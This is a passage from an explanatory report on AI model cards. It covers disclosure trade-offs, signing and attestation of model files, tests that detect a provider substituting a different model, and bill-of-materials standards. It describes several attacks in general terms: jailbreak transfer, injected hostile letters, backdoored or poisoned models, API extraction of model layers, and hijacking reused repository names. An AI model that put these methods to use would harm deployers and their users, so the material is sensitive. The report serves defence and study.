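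Other scoring systems can give very different results. Mamirov and colleagues also built a scorecard in which three language models search public documents, grade them and vote. It cost less than $3 to run on 50 models. It gave xAI about 80%, among the highest scores, while the index gave it 14 out of 100. The two systems award points for different things. The scorecard gives 45 of its 100 points for safety evaluation and critical risks, and only one for naming the models that a model depends on, so a developer could hide its base model and still score 99. Timing may also have helped xAI, because the index graded Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for the later Grok 4.1, which concentrate on refusals, attacks and dangerous uses.

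Even on that more generous scorecard, the 50 models together lost 148 of 200 possible points in the deceptive behaviour category and 124 of 200 in the hallucinations category. Each category is worth up to 4 points per model.

### Late, thin and missing documentation

A card is most useful before people adopt the model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next passed three million downloads within about three months of its release, so a risk assessment published a few months after release would have come too late for most of its audience. One question in the index is whether the developer tested the model for risks before releasing it and published the results at the same time as the model. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI passed, and the nine that failed included Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI. Because the answer is yes or no, it does not show whether a company that failed published late, published too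 little to count, or published nothing.

Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, so lack of time is a weak excuse. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help sell a model, while published risks could expose the company to lawsuits.

Documentation can also become outdated after release. Mamirov and colleagues observe that a model's documents are rarely updated to match major changes to the model. All 13 companies in the index publish a list of changes, but Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI disclose no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Customers of these six may have trouble telling whether an old test result still applies to the model they are using.

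The average score for large companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers changed the questions in between. They wrote 55 new ones, kept only 9 unchanged and made several of the others stricter, so the drop is weaker evidence of declining disclosure than it appears. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, despite its high overall standing, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that sent in a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and NVIDIA were among those that declined to take part in 2025.

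More recent evidence is less detailed. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety think tank, graded nine companies on six topics, including information sharing. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that no company received an A on any topic, and that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey. These company-wide grades don't show whether a particular model had a proper card on the day of its release.

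A company may also document its open and closed models differently. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models whose names give their rough size in billions of weights. The card's opening lines give the licence and describe the models as text-only and able to use tools such as web search and Python. For o3, the closed model in the index, OpenAI earned no point on the basic properties question, which requires the developer to disclose the model's size, architecture and other essentials.

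## Whether disclosure helps attackers more than defenders

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer, the usual network for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. OpenAI left out the model's size, the hardware and computing power, the make-up of the training data and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

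Developers may withhold details about a model because rivals could copy a good design, or for safety, because a model is easier to attack when attackers know more about it. If the safety argument is right, some entries on the Larkfield card would do more harm than good.

### The case for secrecy

The safety argument against disclosure rests on three claims. The first is that details of a model's design and ancestry make attacks easier. The research on inherited weaknesses supports this claim as strongly as it supports disclosure, because jailbreaks transferred best to a model from its own base. If attackers learn that the insurer's product runs on a copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, they can download that model and try thousands of attacks in private before sending a letter. Without the name, they have to experiment on the live product, where each failure takes time and somebody may notice.

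Another claim is that attackers can read published documents too. Appel concedes that the public security section she proposes might help people craft inputs that fool the model, especially if the model is open source. A machine-readable inventory could be worse than a prose card, because an attacker with a new exploit for one base model could search for every product that lists that model.

The last claim is that defenders lose less than attackers when a model card omits information. The insurer can test the product, restrict what it can reach and write penalties into the contract without knowing the base model. Many defenders might not use the extra information, and nobody has tested whether a fuller card makes a system safer. According to Appel, the aim of any security measure is to raise the attacker's costs as much as possible at the least expense to the defender. Leaving a line out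 of a card does well by that standard because it costs the developer nothing.

The weakness in the argument that disclosure helps attackers more than defenders is that it groups developers with deployers. Withholding details doesn't burden the developer, but an insurer that deploys the model has to do extra testing and can't match warnings to its product. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much the deployer needs each detail and how long that detail would stay secret anyway.

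### What large developers withhold now

OpenAI has not returned to its earlier openness with closed models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces the change from a long research paper for GPT-3, through the GPT-4 report, to information scattered across system cards, launch posts and model pages for the GPT-5 models. Among the six companies that Wan and colleagues scored in all three editions of their transparency index, OpenAI ranked second in 2023 and second to last in 2025.

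Security explains only some nondisclosure. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that OpenAI does not name its main sources of licensed data. A list of those sources would be little use to someone writing jailbreaks, but it might help an attacker find a publisher whose data they could poison by breaking into its systems.

Wan and colleagues also found that companies selling mainly to businesses disclose considerably more than those selling to consumers. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places. Attackers target business customers too, so if disclosure were very dangerous, these companies would have as much reason as any to avoid it. The more likely explanation for their disclosure is that business customers ask more questions, though their models may instead attract fewer attackers.

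Other developers publish what OpenAI withheld in 2023. NVIDIA's *gemma 4 26b a4b it* (2026), a card for a version of one of Google's open-weight models, gives details that the model's files would mostly reveal anyway: 30 layers, 128 experts with 8 active per token, 25.2 billion weights and the name of the base model. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google promised more essential information about its closed models than earlier cards gave, hoping to help developers build more robust products.

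### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic argument against relying on secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers, including one that the system should still be safe if it fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers now take this to mean that everything except the key can be public. The key is short, and if it leaks, users can replace it without changing the rest of the system. Publishing the design also lets outside experts try to break it before anyone depends on it.

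François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. They argue that relying solely on hidden information does more harm than good, because adversaries find their own ways to uncover it. They recommend "defense in depth", building a system so that no single exploit can compromise it. Mitchell was the lead author of the original model card paper, so she would be expected to support more cards, but the argument is standard in computer security.

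The principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything but its key is public applies only partly to models, because a model has nothing quite like a key. The weights are the nearest equivalent, but they are huge and expensive to replace, and in an open-weight model they are already public. Once attackers know about a flaw in the weights, the developer cannot make that knowledge useless by changing one small secret. A fix usually means more training, which may not work. Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded even on versions trained for safety. Each derived model also keeps the flaw until its own publisher deals with it, so an attacker could benefit for years from one careless disclosure.

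Kerckhoffs wanted designers not to depend on secrecy, but he did not tell them to publish their designs. The vendor could assume that attackers know everything, limit the model's permissions accordingly, and still keep the design private.

The insurer should also assume that attackers know the base model, but it can't prepare for them properly without knowing the base model itself. The principle is therefore a strong reason to tell customers and a weaker one to tell the public. The difficulty of patching is another reason to tell customers, because if no fix is coming, they have to protect themselves, for example by removing the model's access to a tool or having a person read every draft.

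### How well the secrets keep

Outsiders can recover some of what developers hide for little money. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the whole final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the public interface for less than $20. This also revealed each model's width, the length of the lists of numbers it passes from layer to layer. They found the exact width of the more capable gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200. OpenAI had approved the work on the final layers, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

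In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. They warned that closed interfaces may give providers "a false sense of security", and they saw no obvious way to fix the leak without drastically changing the model's design or making the service considerably less useful.

The new restrictions have helped, however. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that needs only what current interfaces still reveal. Across 32 open models, its estimates of width were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with more than 3 billion weights, its estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%, even when the method was given the correct width. For a model with 32 layers, an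 error of that size would mean an estimate of about 15 or 49 layers.

The method used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack would have needed, typically about 400 billion for each model. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that costs $400,000. Ellis and colleagues did not try it on a commercial service, and their largest model had 30 billion weights. They correctly conclude that current interfaces do not fully hide a model's design, but their results also show that a provider can make a secret much more expensive to uncover.

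A network's width is also far less useful to an attacker than the name of its base model or the way it routes tokens between experts. The base model's name is harder to protect because a single slip can reveal it, as happened with Cursor's Composer 2. Secrecy therefore seems to work best for the details that are least useful to both attackers and defenders.

### Who should receive which details

Developers can give different information to different readers instead of publishing everything or nothing. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026), Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that readers make different decisions, and that no single report can serve them all. Their work centres on investors, but the point applies equally to security. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI promised further technical details to selected third parties, who would advise it on how open to be. The European Union's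 rules also separate what developers give to regulators from what they give to companies that build on a model.

Developers could decide where to disclose each detail on a model card by asking who gains most from it. They should publish details that attackers can easily get or can't do much with. Details that would help attackers but that customers need to run the product belong in the documents that come with a contract. Details that only help someone check the developer's work can go to regulators and independent testers.

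| Entry | Who should receive it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and release | Anyone | Users must match it against warnings, and attackers can often guess it. |
| File format and signed hashes | Anyone | They let users spot a tampered file and reveal no weakness. |
| Named training datasets | Anyone | Users may learn later that one contains poison. |
| Types of attack tested, with success rates | Anyone | Deployers use the rates to set permissions. |
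| Contact address and place for warnings | Anyone | People outside the contract also find flaws. |
| Router rules and filter thresholds | Customers under contract | Customers need them for realistic tests, and attackers could aim for the gaps. |
| Tools and permissions inside the product | Customers under contract | They determine the damage that a successful attack can do. |
| Exact prompts that still work | Regulators and testers | A deployer can limit the model without them. |
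| Full training records | Regulators and testers | Checking them takes time and expertise that few customers have. |

Confidential documents also have problems. An attacker can become a customer, and a document that goes to 500 companies will probably leak. A secrecy clause might stop the vendor from passing on what it learned from the consultancy, which would leave the insurer no better off. For open-weight models, the middle group hardly exists because the consultancy has no contract with most of the people who download its model.

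### The base model's name, filter thresholds and unpatched flaws

The base model's name is the hardest entry to judge because it helps both attackers and defenders so much, but defenders need it more. An attacker who guesses wrong can try the next popular open-weight family, while a wrong guess could leave the insurer exposed to a flaw that everyone else has dealt with.

Naming the base model is less risky when its weights are closed. Google DeepMind's (2026) card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for robots, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash under "model dependencies." Attackers can send prompts to Gemini 3.5 Flash, but they can't download it and work on its weights.

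By contrast, a developer can reasonably keep a filter's threshold off the public model card. A filter typically scores each message and blocks those above the threshold. Someone who has a copy of the filter and knows the threshold can keep rewording a message until it scores just below. The threshold is also short, secret and easy to replace, which makes it the closest thing in these systems to the key in Kerckhoffs's principle.

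The card can give the filter's error rates instead of its threshold. Suppose the filter stops 95% of hostile letters and wrongly stops 2% of genuine ones. If the insurer receives 10,000 letters a day, 20 of them hostile, one hostile letter will get through on an average day and about 200 genuine ones will wait for a clerk. The insurer can plan its staffing from these figures. It needs the threshold only if it wants to adjust the filter.

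Software companies usually fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. Carlini and colleagues could wait for a fix because the weakness they found was in the interface, which OpenAI and Google could change. If a flaw is in the weights and nobody can fix it, waiting for a patch could delay publication indefinitely.

The online shop from the Larkfield example shows what the choice depends on. Its model obeys 14% of 20 hostile emails a day, or 2.8 emails. Suppose that each costs the shop $50 in false refunds, for a daily loss of $140. Suppose also that publishing the flaw attracts more and better attackers, so that the model obeys 20% of 40 emails. The loss rises to $400 for a shop that ignores the warning. A shop that reads it and withdraws the refund tool might lose only $1 per email, or $8 a day. If a share r of all such shops act on the warning, the average daily loss is

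average loss = $8 × r + $400 × (1 − r)

This is below $140 only if r is more than about two thirds. A private warning would be better than either choice, because the shops could protect themselves without attracting new attackers. Larkfield can't send one if it doesn't know who downloaded its model. Silence also becomes less attractive over time, because attackers may find the flaw themselves. The shops would then lose $400 a day anyway, and a public warning would help even if only a few shops responded.

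Larkfield can make disclosure more likely to help defenders than attackers by publishing the kind of flaw and how often attacks succeed, while reserving the exact prompts for testers. The shop can withdraw the refund tool without a working prompt, but it would need one to check a fix, so Larkfield should release the prompts to users when it publishes a new version.

### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

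In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images that don't match any in databases of known material. It gives each image a risk score, which helps human reviewers decide what to examine first. OpenAI published a model card for the classifier, even though this should be one of the best cases for secrecy because the people trying to evade it are committing serious crimes.

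*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the card covers the classifier's architecture, intended use, categories, basic facts about the data, and performance. The card also shows a serious weakness. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

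A platform that knows this can send more images to human reviewers and press OpenAI to close the gap. Other published figures help with planning. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's alerts in one test on images from live services, so a platform could expect about 280 false alarms in every 1,000 alerts.

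Withholding information has caused harm in this field. François and colleagues write that a platform's engineers usually can't tell which of two quite different methods a vendor's detector uses, and that organisations routinely give up on tools they cannot evaluate.

The card helps platforms much more than it helps offenders. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, OpenAI provides the classifier only to vetted organisations, through its own service, so offenders have no copy to test images on privately. The card's error rates do not reveal the score at which a particular platform acts.

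The figures by race are the most troubling part, because offenders can use them to learn which victims the classifier is more likely to miss. Rodriguez and colleagues reply that hiding a risk doesn't remove it, and that greater transparency has reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. This is a good reason to publish if OpenAI then fixes the problem. If the racial gap remains in a year, the disclosure will look much harder to justify.

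François and colleagues also suggested a way to get such figures from other developers. A trusted body, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, would keep a set of verified test images on a closed server. Developers would submit their models and receive results to put on their cards, without handling the images. Fewer than five classifiers for new abuse material were on the market when they wrote in April, so a single test could cover nearly all of them. For now, no other developer publishes a card for this kind of classifier, so a platform cannot tell whether a rival product would miss less abuse material.

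## How a reader can check that a model card is true

A platform that plans its staffing around the error rates on OpenAI's classifier card has to take OpenAI's word for them. The online shop is in the same position with much of Larkfield's card. Developers write their own cards, and Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, point out that readers have to assume the developers are honest. A card can fail its readers in four ways, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others:

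- The card is silent. Suppose Larkfield never names the base model. The count of empty fields by Erfan and colleagues suggests that gaps like this are very common. Cryptography can't help, because there is no statement to check. The shop has to ask Larkfield, read the files, or test the model to work out where it came from.
- The card is false. Larkfield writes that it trained only layers 25 to 32 but in fact trained them all. The shop can catch this by comparing the weights with Heron's. A false account of the training data is much harder to catch, and usually takes a record that someone other than Larkfield made during training.
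- The card is out of date. It describes version 2.0, but the shop has 2.1. A version number and file hashes on the card expose the mismatch.
- The card is true of a different file. Every line is right about the model Larkfield made, but the server delivered something else. Hashes and signatures are made for this case.

### A download that does not match its card

Suppose the shop downloads Larkfield Support 2.1 from a mirror, a server that keeps copies of popular files. Larkfield's card gives the hash of the first weight file as 9f2c…e1. The mirror delivers a file with the right name and size.

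The shop runs the file through the hash function that Larkfield used, typically SHA-256, before loading it. The function turns the file into 64 characters. The result is 41be…07, which doesn't match the hash on the card, so this is not the file the card describes. The shop can't tell why from the hash. Someone may have planted a backdoor, or Larkfield may have replaced the file and forgotten to update the card. Either way, the shop can't rely on the card's other claims about the model, and it should not load the file.

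The check fails if an intruder controls the page that holds the card, because the intruder can replace both the file and its hash. A digital signature lets readers detect this. Larkfield creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. It uses the private key to compute a signature from its list of hashes, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the list. If the intruder changes even one character of the list, the old signature no longer matches, and making a new one requires Larkfield's private key.

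The shop still has to know which key is Larkfield's. Otherwise the intruder can sign the altered files with a different key, and the signature will be valid. The intruder could also send the shop version 2.0, the one that repeated real order numbers, with Larkfield's genuine signature. To catch that, the shop has to check the version number against Larkfield's latest announcement.

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. It isn't evidence that the model is safe, because Larkfield could sign a model that it had poisoned or that somebody else had poisoned without its knowledge.

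A signed card also leaves the shop with only Larkfield's word about the training. An attestation is a signed statement that a named process produced a named file, and it is worth most when the signer is not the party selling the model. Suppose Larkfield trains on a machine with a security chip. The chip records the hashes of the base model, the data, the code and the finished weights, then signs the record with a key that Larkfield can't extract. The shop makes three checks:

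1. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the key.
2. The hash of the finished weights matches the shop's own file.
3. The hash of the base model matches the one published for Heron-8B-Chat, release 1.3.

If all three checks pass, the shop knows that running this code on this base model and this data produced its file. It doesn't know whether the 41,000 conversations are real or whether any were poisoned. It has only their hash, which it can't recompute without a copy of the data.

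### The OpenSSF specification

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes one signature that covers a list of every file in a bundle and each file's hash. The bundle can hold weights, settings, tokenizers and datasets. The signature goes in a separate file, so a publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. That file also contains the list, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.

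Signing everything together is the right choice because a team that checked only the main network or only the memory table would have accepted the altered model in BadEngram. Checking the whole list would have revealed the changed file. The signed bundle can also include the card, so that editing the card or swapping the weights would break the signature.

Publishers can sign with their own keys, certificates from a company's internal system, or Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in to an account and needs no long-term key. In the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking must specify the expected account and login provider. This helps establish who signed, provided the shop knows Larkfield's account. The specification also allows self-signed certificates, which anyone can create in any name, so the word "signed" on a card means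 little without the signer's identity.

There is little evidence of adoption. HiddenLayer, whose staff helped write the specification, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models, or of downloaders who check the signatures. So far, the format also does little to help readers check a card's content. Maruseac and colleagues left room for extra fields and plan to add training data sources, model version and hardware, but the launch version did not include them.

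### Reused repository names

Many programs fetch a model by name alone. On Hugging Face, a name has two parts, the publisher and the model. In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Saraf and Balassiano of the security company Palo Alto Networks found that anyone can register a publisher's name after the publisher deletes its account. If Larkfield closed its account, an attacker could register the name "Larkfield", upload an altered model under the old model's name and copy the old card word for word.

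When an account is deleted, the shop has some warning because downloads fail until the attacker uploads something. A company takeover can lead to the same attack without an outage. If another company bought Larkfield and moved the model to its own account, Hugging Face would redirect the old name to the new one and the shop's software would keep working. If Larkfield's old account then disappeared and an attacker registered the name, the redirect would stop and the shop would receive the attacker's file.

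Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. For each platform, they registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model with hidden code and gained remote access to the environment that ran it. Google had marked the model on Vertex AI as verified. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. Google now scans daily for models whose publisher has gone, but the researchers wrote in September 2025 that the underlying problem remained.

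They mainly advise requesting a model by its exact version as well as its name. Hugging Face identifies each version by a hash, so an attacker's new repository would not contain the requested version and the download would fail. But a shop that set its software to use version 2.0 would not receive the fix in 2.1 until somebody changed the setting. For sensitive uses, they also suggest checking the model and keeping a private copy.

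### Recording the training run

Several research systems try to replace a developer's account of how it trained a model with a record that outsiders can check. They differ mostly in whom the reader has to trust.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) proposes trusting an independent platform. A developer uploads a base model, a dataset and settings, and the platform trains the model, hashes everything and signs a bill of materials. Developers can't run their own code there, because it could falsify the record. The prototype handles only classification and regression in Google's TensorFlow, so the consultancy could not have made its language model on it. The platform also would not detect a poisoned dataset in a valid format.

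The other systems rely on hardware. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and it can sign a statement about the code it ran. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) runs the stages of a model's life inside such environments. Each stage's record contains the hash of the records for its inputs, and all the records go into a log that nobody can rewrite undetected. If everyone had taken part, the insurer could trace its model back through the consultancy to the laboratory. Atlas could not yet cover graphics processors, which do most AI training, as fully as ordinary processors.

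Duddu and colleagues use the same kind of hardware to prove individual claims in a model card. For an accuracy figure, the sealed program loads the model and the test set, computes the score, and signs it together with the hashes of both. The developer then can't report a higher score or secretly test a different model. They produce the result in the format that Hugging Face cards use for structured data. They note that an attestation proves which computation ran, not that the computation was correct, so training code with a bug would still get a valid attestation.

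AICert, from the start-up Mithril Security, grew out of a demonstration called PoisonGPT. Millet writes in *AICert v1.0* that the company altered an open model to spread misinformation and that standard benchmarks didn't detect the change. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that logs what a computer loads from the moment it starts. Mithril Security explains that the chip signs the log with a key that outsiders can't forge, and that the last entries tie the finished weights to the training inputs. AICert so far covers only fine-tuning.

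| System | What it ties together | Whom the reader must trust | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | Base model, dataset, settings, software environment, finished model | The platform that runs the training | About 0.4 seconds per record, however long the training |
| Atlas | The inputs and outputs of each stage, linked to earlier stages | The processor's maker and the log's operator | Under 8% extra training time in early tests |
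| Laminator | A model and its training data, a score and its test set, or an answer and its question | The processor's maker and whoever approved the measuring code | Up to 0.32% extra for training, 39% to 3,955% for a single answer |
| AICert | Weights, fine-tuning code and data | The chip's maker and Mithril's software | None, according to Mithril |

The 3,955% overhead is less serious than it looks, because signing takes about 30 milliseconds and the smallest model in the test needed less than one to answer. Laminator also tests having the hardware certify an ordinary software key once, then using that key to sign each answer. By the paper's timings, this reduces the overhead to between 17% and 117%. Its small percentages for training understate the added time, because they are measured against a model already running in sealed hardware. The largest model tested had under 15 million weights,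 and a text model with 2 million took 59 hours to train.

A follow-up, *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to large language models on NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor, with less than 11% overhead for common operations. Its guarantee, like that of Spoczynski and colleagues, does not cover physical attacks on the hardware.

Computing time is therefore a smaller obstacle than getting developers to take part. They have to volunteer, accept limits on how they train, and in most cases move to particular machines. The record they get is also easy to oversell. Mithril Security advertises proof that a developer did not train on copyrighted or biased data, but its *Welcome to AICert!* says that somebody still has to inspect the data and the code, and it warns against using the tool in production. If the dataset is secret, the hash lets an inspector confirm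 later that the developer has not swapped the data, but the shop cannot inspect the data itself.

### Which model a service runs

Customers of a closed service have no model file to hash. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* describes the risk that an auditor honestly certifies one model and the provider then deploys another. Signed answers like Laminator's would prevent this, but only if the provider cooperated. Otherwise, customers can only send prompts and judge the replies.

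*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, is a test for a provider that sells access to an open-weight model but answers some requests with a cheaper one. The tester sends 200 prompts and uses a local copy of the advertised model to work out how improbable each reply is. For each token, s is the surprisal (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token), H is the surprisal to expect at that point, and σ² is its variance. Each reply then gets a score, summed over its tokens:

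z = Σ(s − H) ÷ √(Σσ²)

Replies from the advertised model should mostly score near zero and very rarely above 3. The tester corrects for temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are, and then counts the replies that score above 3. The service fails if it produces more of these than honest services do under a range of ordinary settings.

The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 services that ran the model they claimed to run. When 10% of replies came from a substitute model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor. With ordinary user settings, however, the test never detected a previous Qwen release, served from its developer's own platform, when it supplied 10% of replies, and detected it only 7% of the time when it supplied 25%.

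When cheating is rare, even an audit with a low false alarm rate can flag more honest services than cheating ones. Suppose a regulator tests 100 services, of which five answer a tenth of requests with another model. If the audit detects 69% of cheating services and wrongly flags 6.9% of honest ones, it would flag about three of the five cheating services and about seven of the 95 honest ones. The regulator should run a second audit with new prompts before accusing anyone.

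The hardest problem is that honest providers also change their settings. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) studied services that sell coding agents, where a provider may legitimately add instructions or switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning. It tried six earlier tests on honest services running one Qwen model in nine permitted configurations. Every test wrongly flagged some of them, and three rejected every audit when reasoning was off. One of the six was the test in *AgentProv* (2026), which identifies a model by the tools it chooses and had caught every substitution among 630 pairs of models. A perfect detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a test is reliable unless the honest services in the experiment also varied their settings.

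Loosening the tests did not help, because any tolerance wide enough to accept the permitted configurations also accepted three modified copies of the model. On the scale that Lu and colleagues used, three permitted configurations lay 4.6 to 13.5 units from the default, while the modified copies lay only 1.7 to 3.1 units away. One of those copies had lost its ability to refuse harmful requests.

CertClaim instead compares a service with each permitted configuration and passes it only if one of them explains all the evidence by itself. With the same evidence, false accusations against the Qwen services fell from 68.6% to 1.4%. Across eight advertised models, the chance that it ranked a substitute as more suspicious than an honest service averaged more than 99%, compared with less than 77% for the earlier tests.

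CertClaim's test needs a list of the permitted configurations, which is a good reason to put them on a model card. It also needs a trusted sample of the real model's behaviour. For a closed model, that sample comes from the developer's own service, so the test can detect a dishonest reseller but not a change the developer has made to its own model.

### Whether one model descends from another

When a vendor doesn't name the model behind its product, an insurer may want to know whether that model descends from, say, Qwen. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the observation that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little. The tester sends many varied prompts to the product and to its possible parent and counts how often their outputs agree. Unrelated models sometimes agree by chance, so the tester also compares the product with a set of control models,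 and infers descent only if the possible parent agrees with it clearly more often than any control does. If the controls include no model from the true parent's family, the test might mistake a related model for the parent.

*Stemma* (2026) needs the possible parent model's full next-token probabilities but only text from the suspect model. It assumes that the provider doesn't try to evade the test by detecting its prompts and altering the replies. That assumption is reasonable if the provider is careless, but much less so if it is dishonest.

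A developer can use the order of its training examples to test whether someone has built on its model, because models retain more of the data from late in training than from early in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) checks whether a suspect model's behaviour, or just a sample of its text, correlates with that order. Developers shuffle the examples at random, so an unrelated model's output should not correlate with it. The insurer couldn't run this test itself, because it doesn't have the order.

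The vendor's product may also return only a category for each letter, which provides very little data for these tests. The insurer would learn more by requiring the vendor to name the model in the contract and running the tests only when it doubts the answer.

### Cards written by a program

If developers leave cards empty, a program could fill them in from the model's files. NVIDIA's generator filled in 91% of fields with 76% accuracy. Without the developer's documentation, accuracy fell to 61%, or 28% on a stricter measure. NVIDIA's results table gives slightly different averages for other companies' models, with about 89% of fields filled in and 80% accuracy.

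NVIDIA scored each field against the developer's documentation, so the accuracy figure measures how faithfully the tool copies what the developer wrote. If Larkfield's notes gave a false source for its training data, a generated card that repeated it would count as correct.

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, had a language model write cards for 48 popular models on Hugging Face from the files and papers in each repository, citing the file behind each statement. Two other language models judged every section, with a third to break ties. The judges found no errors in 26 cards. In each of the other 22, they found one to three wrong sections out of 34.

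Roughly 31 of more than 1,600 sections were wrong, which is impressive, but the sample was an easy one. Toma and colleagues chose models that already had long, detailed cards and left out derived models such as the consultancy's. No person checked the errors that the judges reported, and the judges saw only the files that each card cited. The researchers also tested the effect of removing one type of source at a time. Removing the configuration files made little difference, while removing the papers did the most damage, and most small publishers never write a paper.

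About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size, and about 23% were plausible guesses. Newer language models would probably copy more accurately.

Some errors were already in the repositories. The card for OpenAI's speech recognition model whisper-large-v3 listed 80 audio input channels, as the linked paper does, but the configuration file lists 128. For the language model BLOOM, the paper and the configuration file give vocabulary sizes that differ by 200 entries. A human reader could easily miss such contradictions. A program that listed them would help find cards that are false or out of date, even if it didn't write the cards itself.

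## Standards proposed for documenting deployed models

A program can catch a contradiction between a model card and a configuration file only if it can find the same fact in both. This is hard because developers name and arrange the sections of their cards as they please. Security agencies and standards bodies have proposed that developers record an agreed set of facts in agreed places, and most of the proposals adapt the bill of materials used for ordinary software.

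Agencies have mostly written lists of minimum elements, which name the facts to record. Open-source communities maintain the data formats, chiefly CycloneDX and SPDX, which specify how to write those facts so that programs can read them. An assessor needs both, because programs cannot read documents that follow no standard format, and the formats alone let authors leave out almost anything.

### The G7 list

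The most detailed list of elements for an AI software bill of materials comes from the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, which published it with the European Commission on 12 May 2026. It has 50 elements in seven clusters, which the agencies' experts developed between August 2025 and February 2026 from an outline in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to the French agency ANSSI's page on the list, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), it covers what people can reasonably expect from such an inventory, and the agencies will probably adapt it as AI changes.

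| Cluster | Elements | What the author records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Facts about the inventory itself, such as its author, signature, date and the tool that produced it, and how components relate |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole product: its producer, components, data flow and use of customers' data |
| Models | 13 | The identity, origins, design and training of each model |
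| Datasets | 10 | The name, hash, provenance, sensitivity and licence of each dataset |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to a hardware inventory |
| Security | 4 | Defences, certifications, the producer's security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

The system-level cluster would help the insurer most, because the insurer is buying a product. The vendor would list every model in the product under "system components", including a smaller one behind a router. It would describe the outside services the product calls, and how any AI agents in it communicate, under "system data flow".

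The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered an element for autonomy, meaning how much a product may do without a person's approval. The group thought this element could help people judge the damage from a compromise, but left it out because countries may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. Assessors therefore lack important information, because a product's autonomy largely determines how much harm a backdoor can do.

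The working group states that the elements on its list are not mandatory and create no requirements, standards or legislation. The law firm Morgan Lewis' note *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts them with the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The group also concedes that an inventory by itself does not secure a supply chain. Organisations have to connect it to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and other tools.

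### The 13 model elements

The working group left the exact encoding to others, so the last column of this table reflects its descriptions and examples.

| Element | What the author records | Likely form |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The producer's name for the model, with any alternatives | Text |
| Identifier | At least one code for looking the model up in databases | Code |
| Version | The producer's version, or "unknown" | Code |
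| Timestamp | When the producer last updated the model | Date |
| Producer | The companies that pre-trained or fine-tuned it | Names |
| Description | Capabilities, limitations, ancestry and the software it depends on | Free text |
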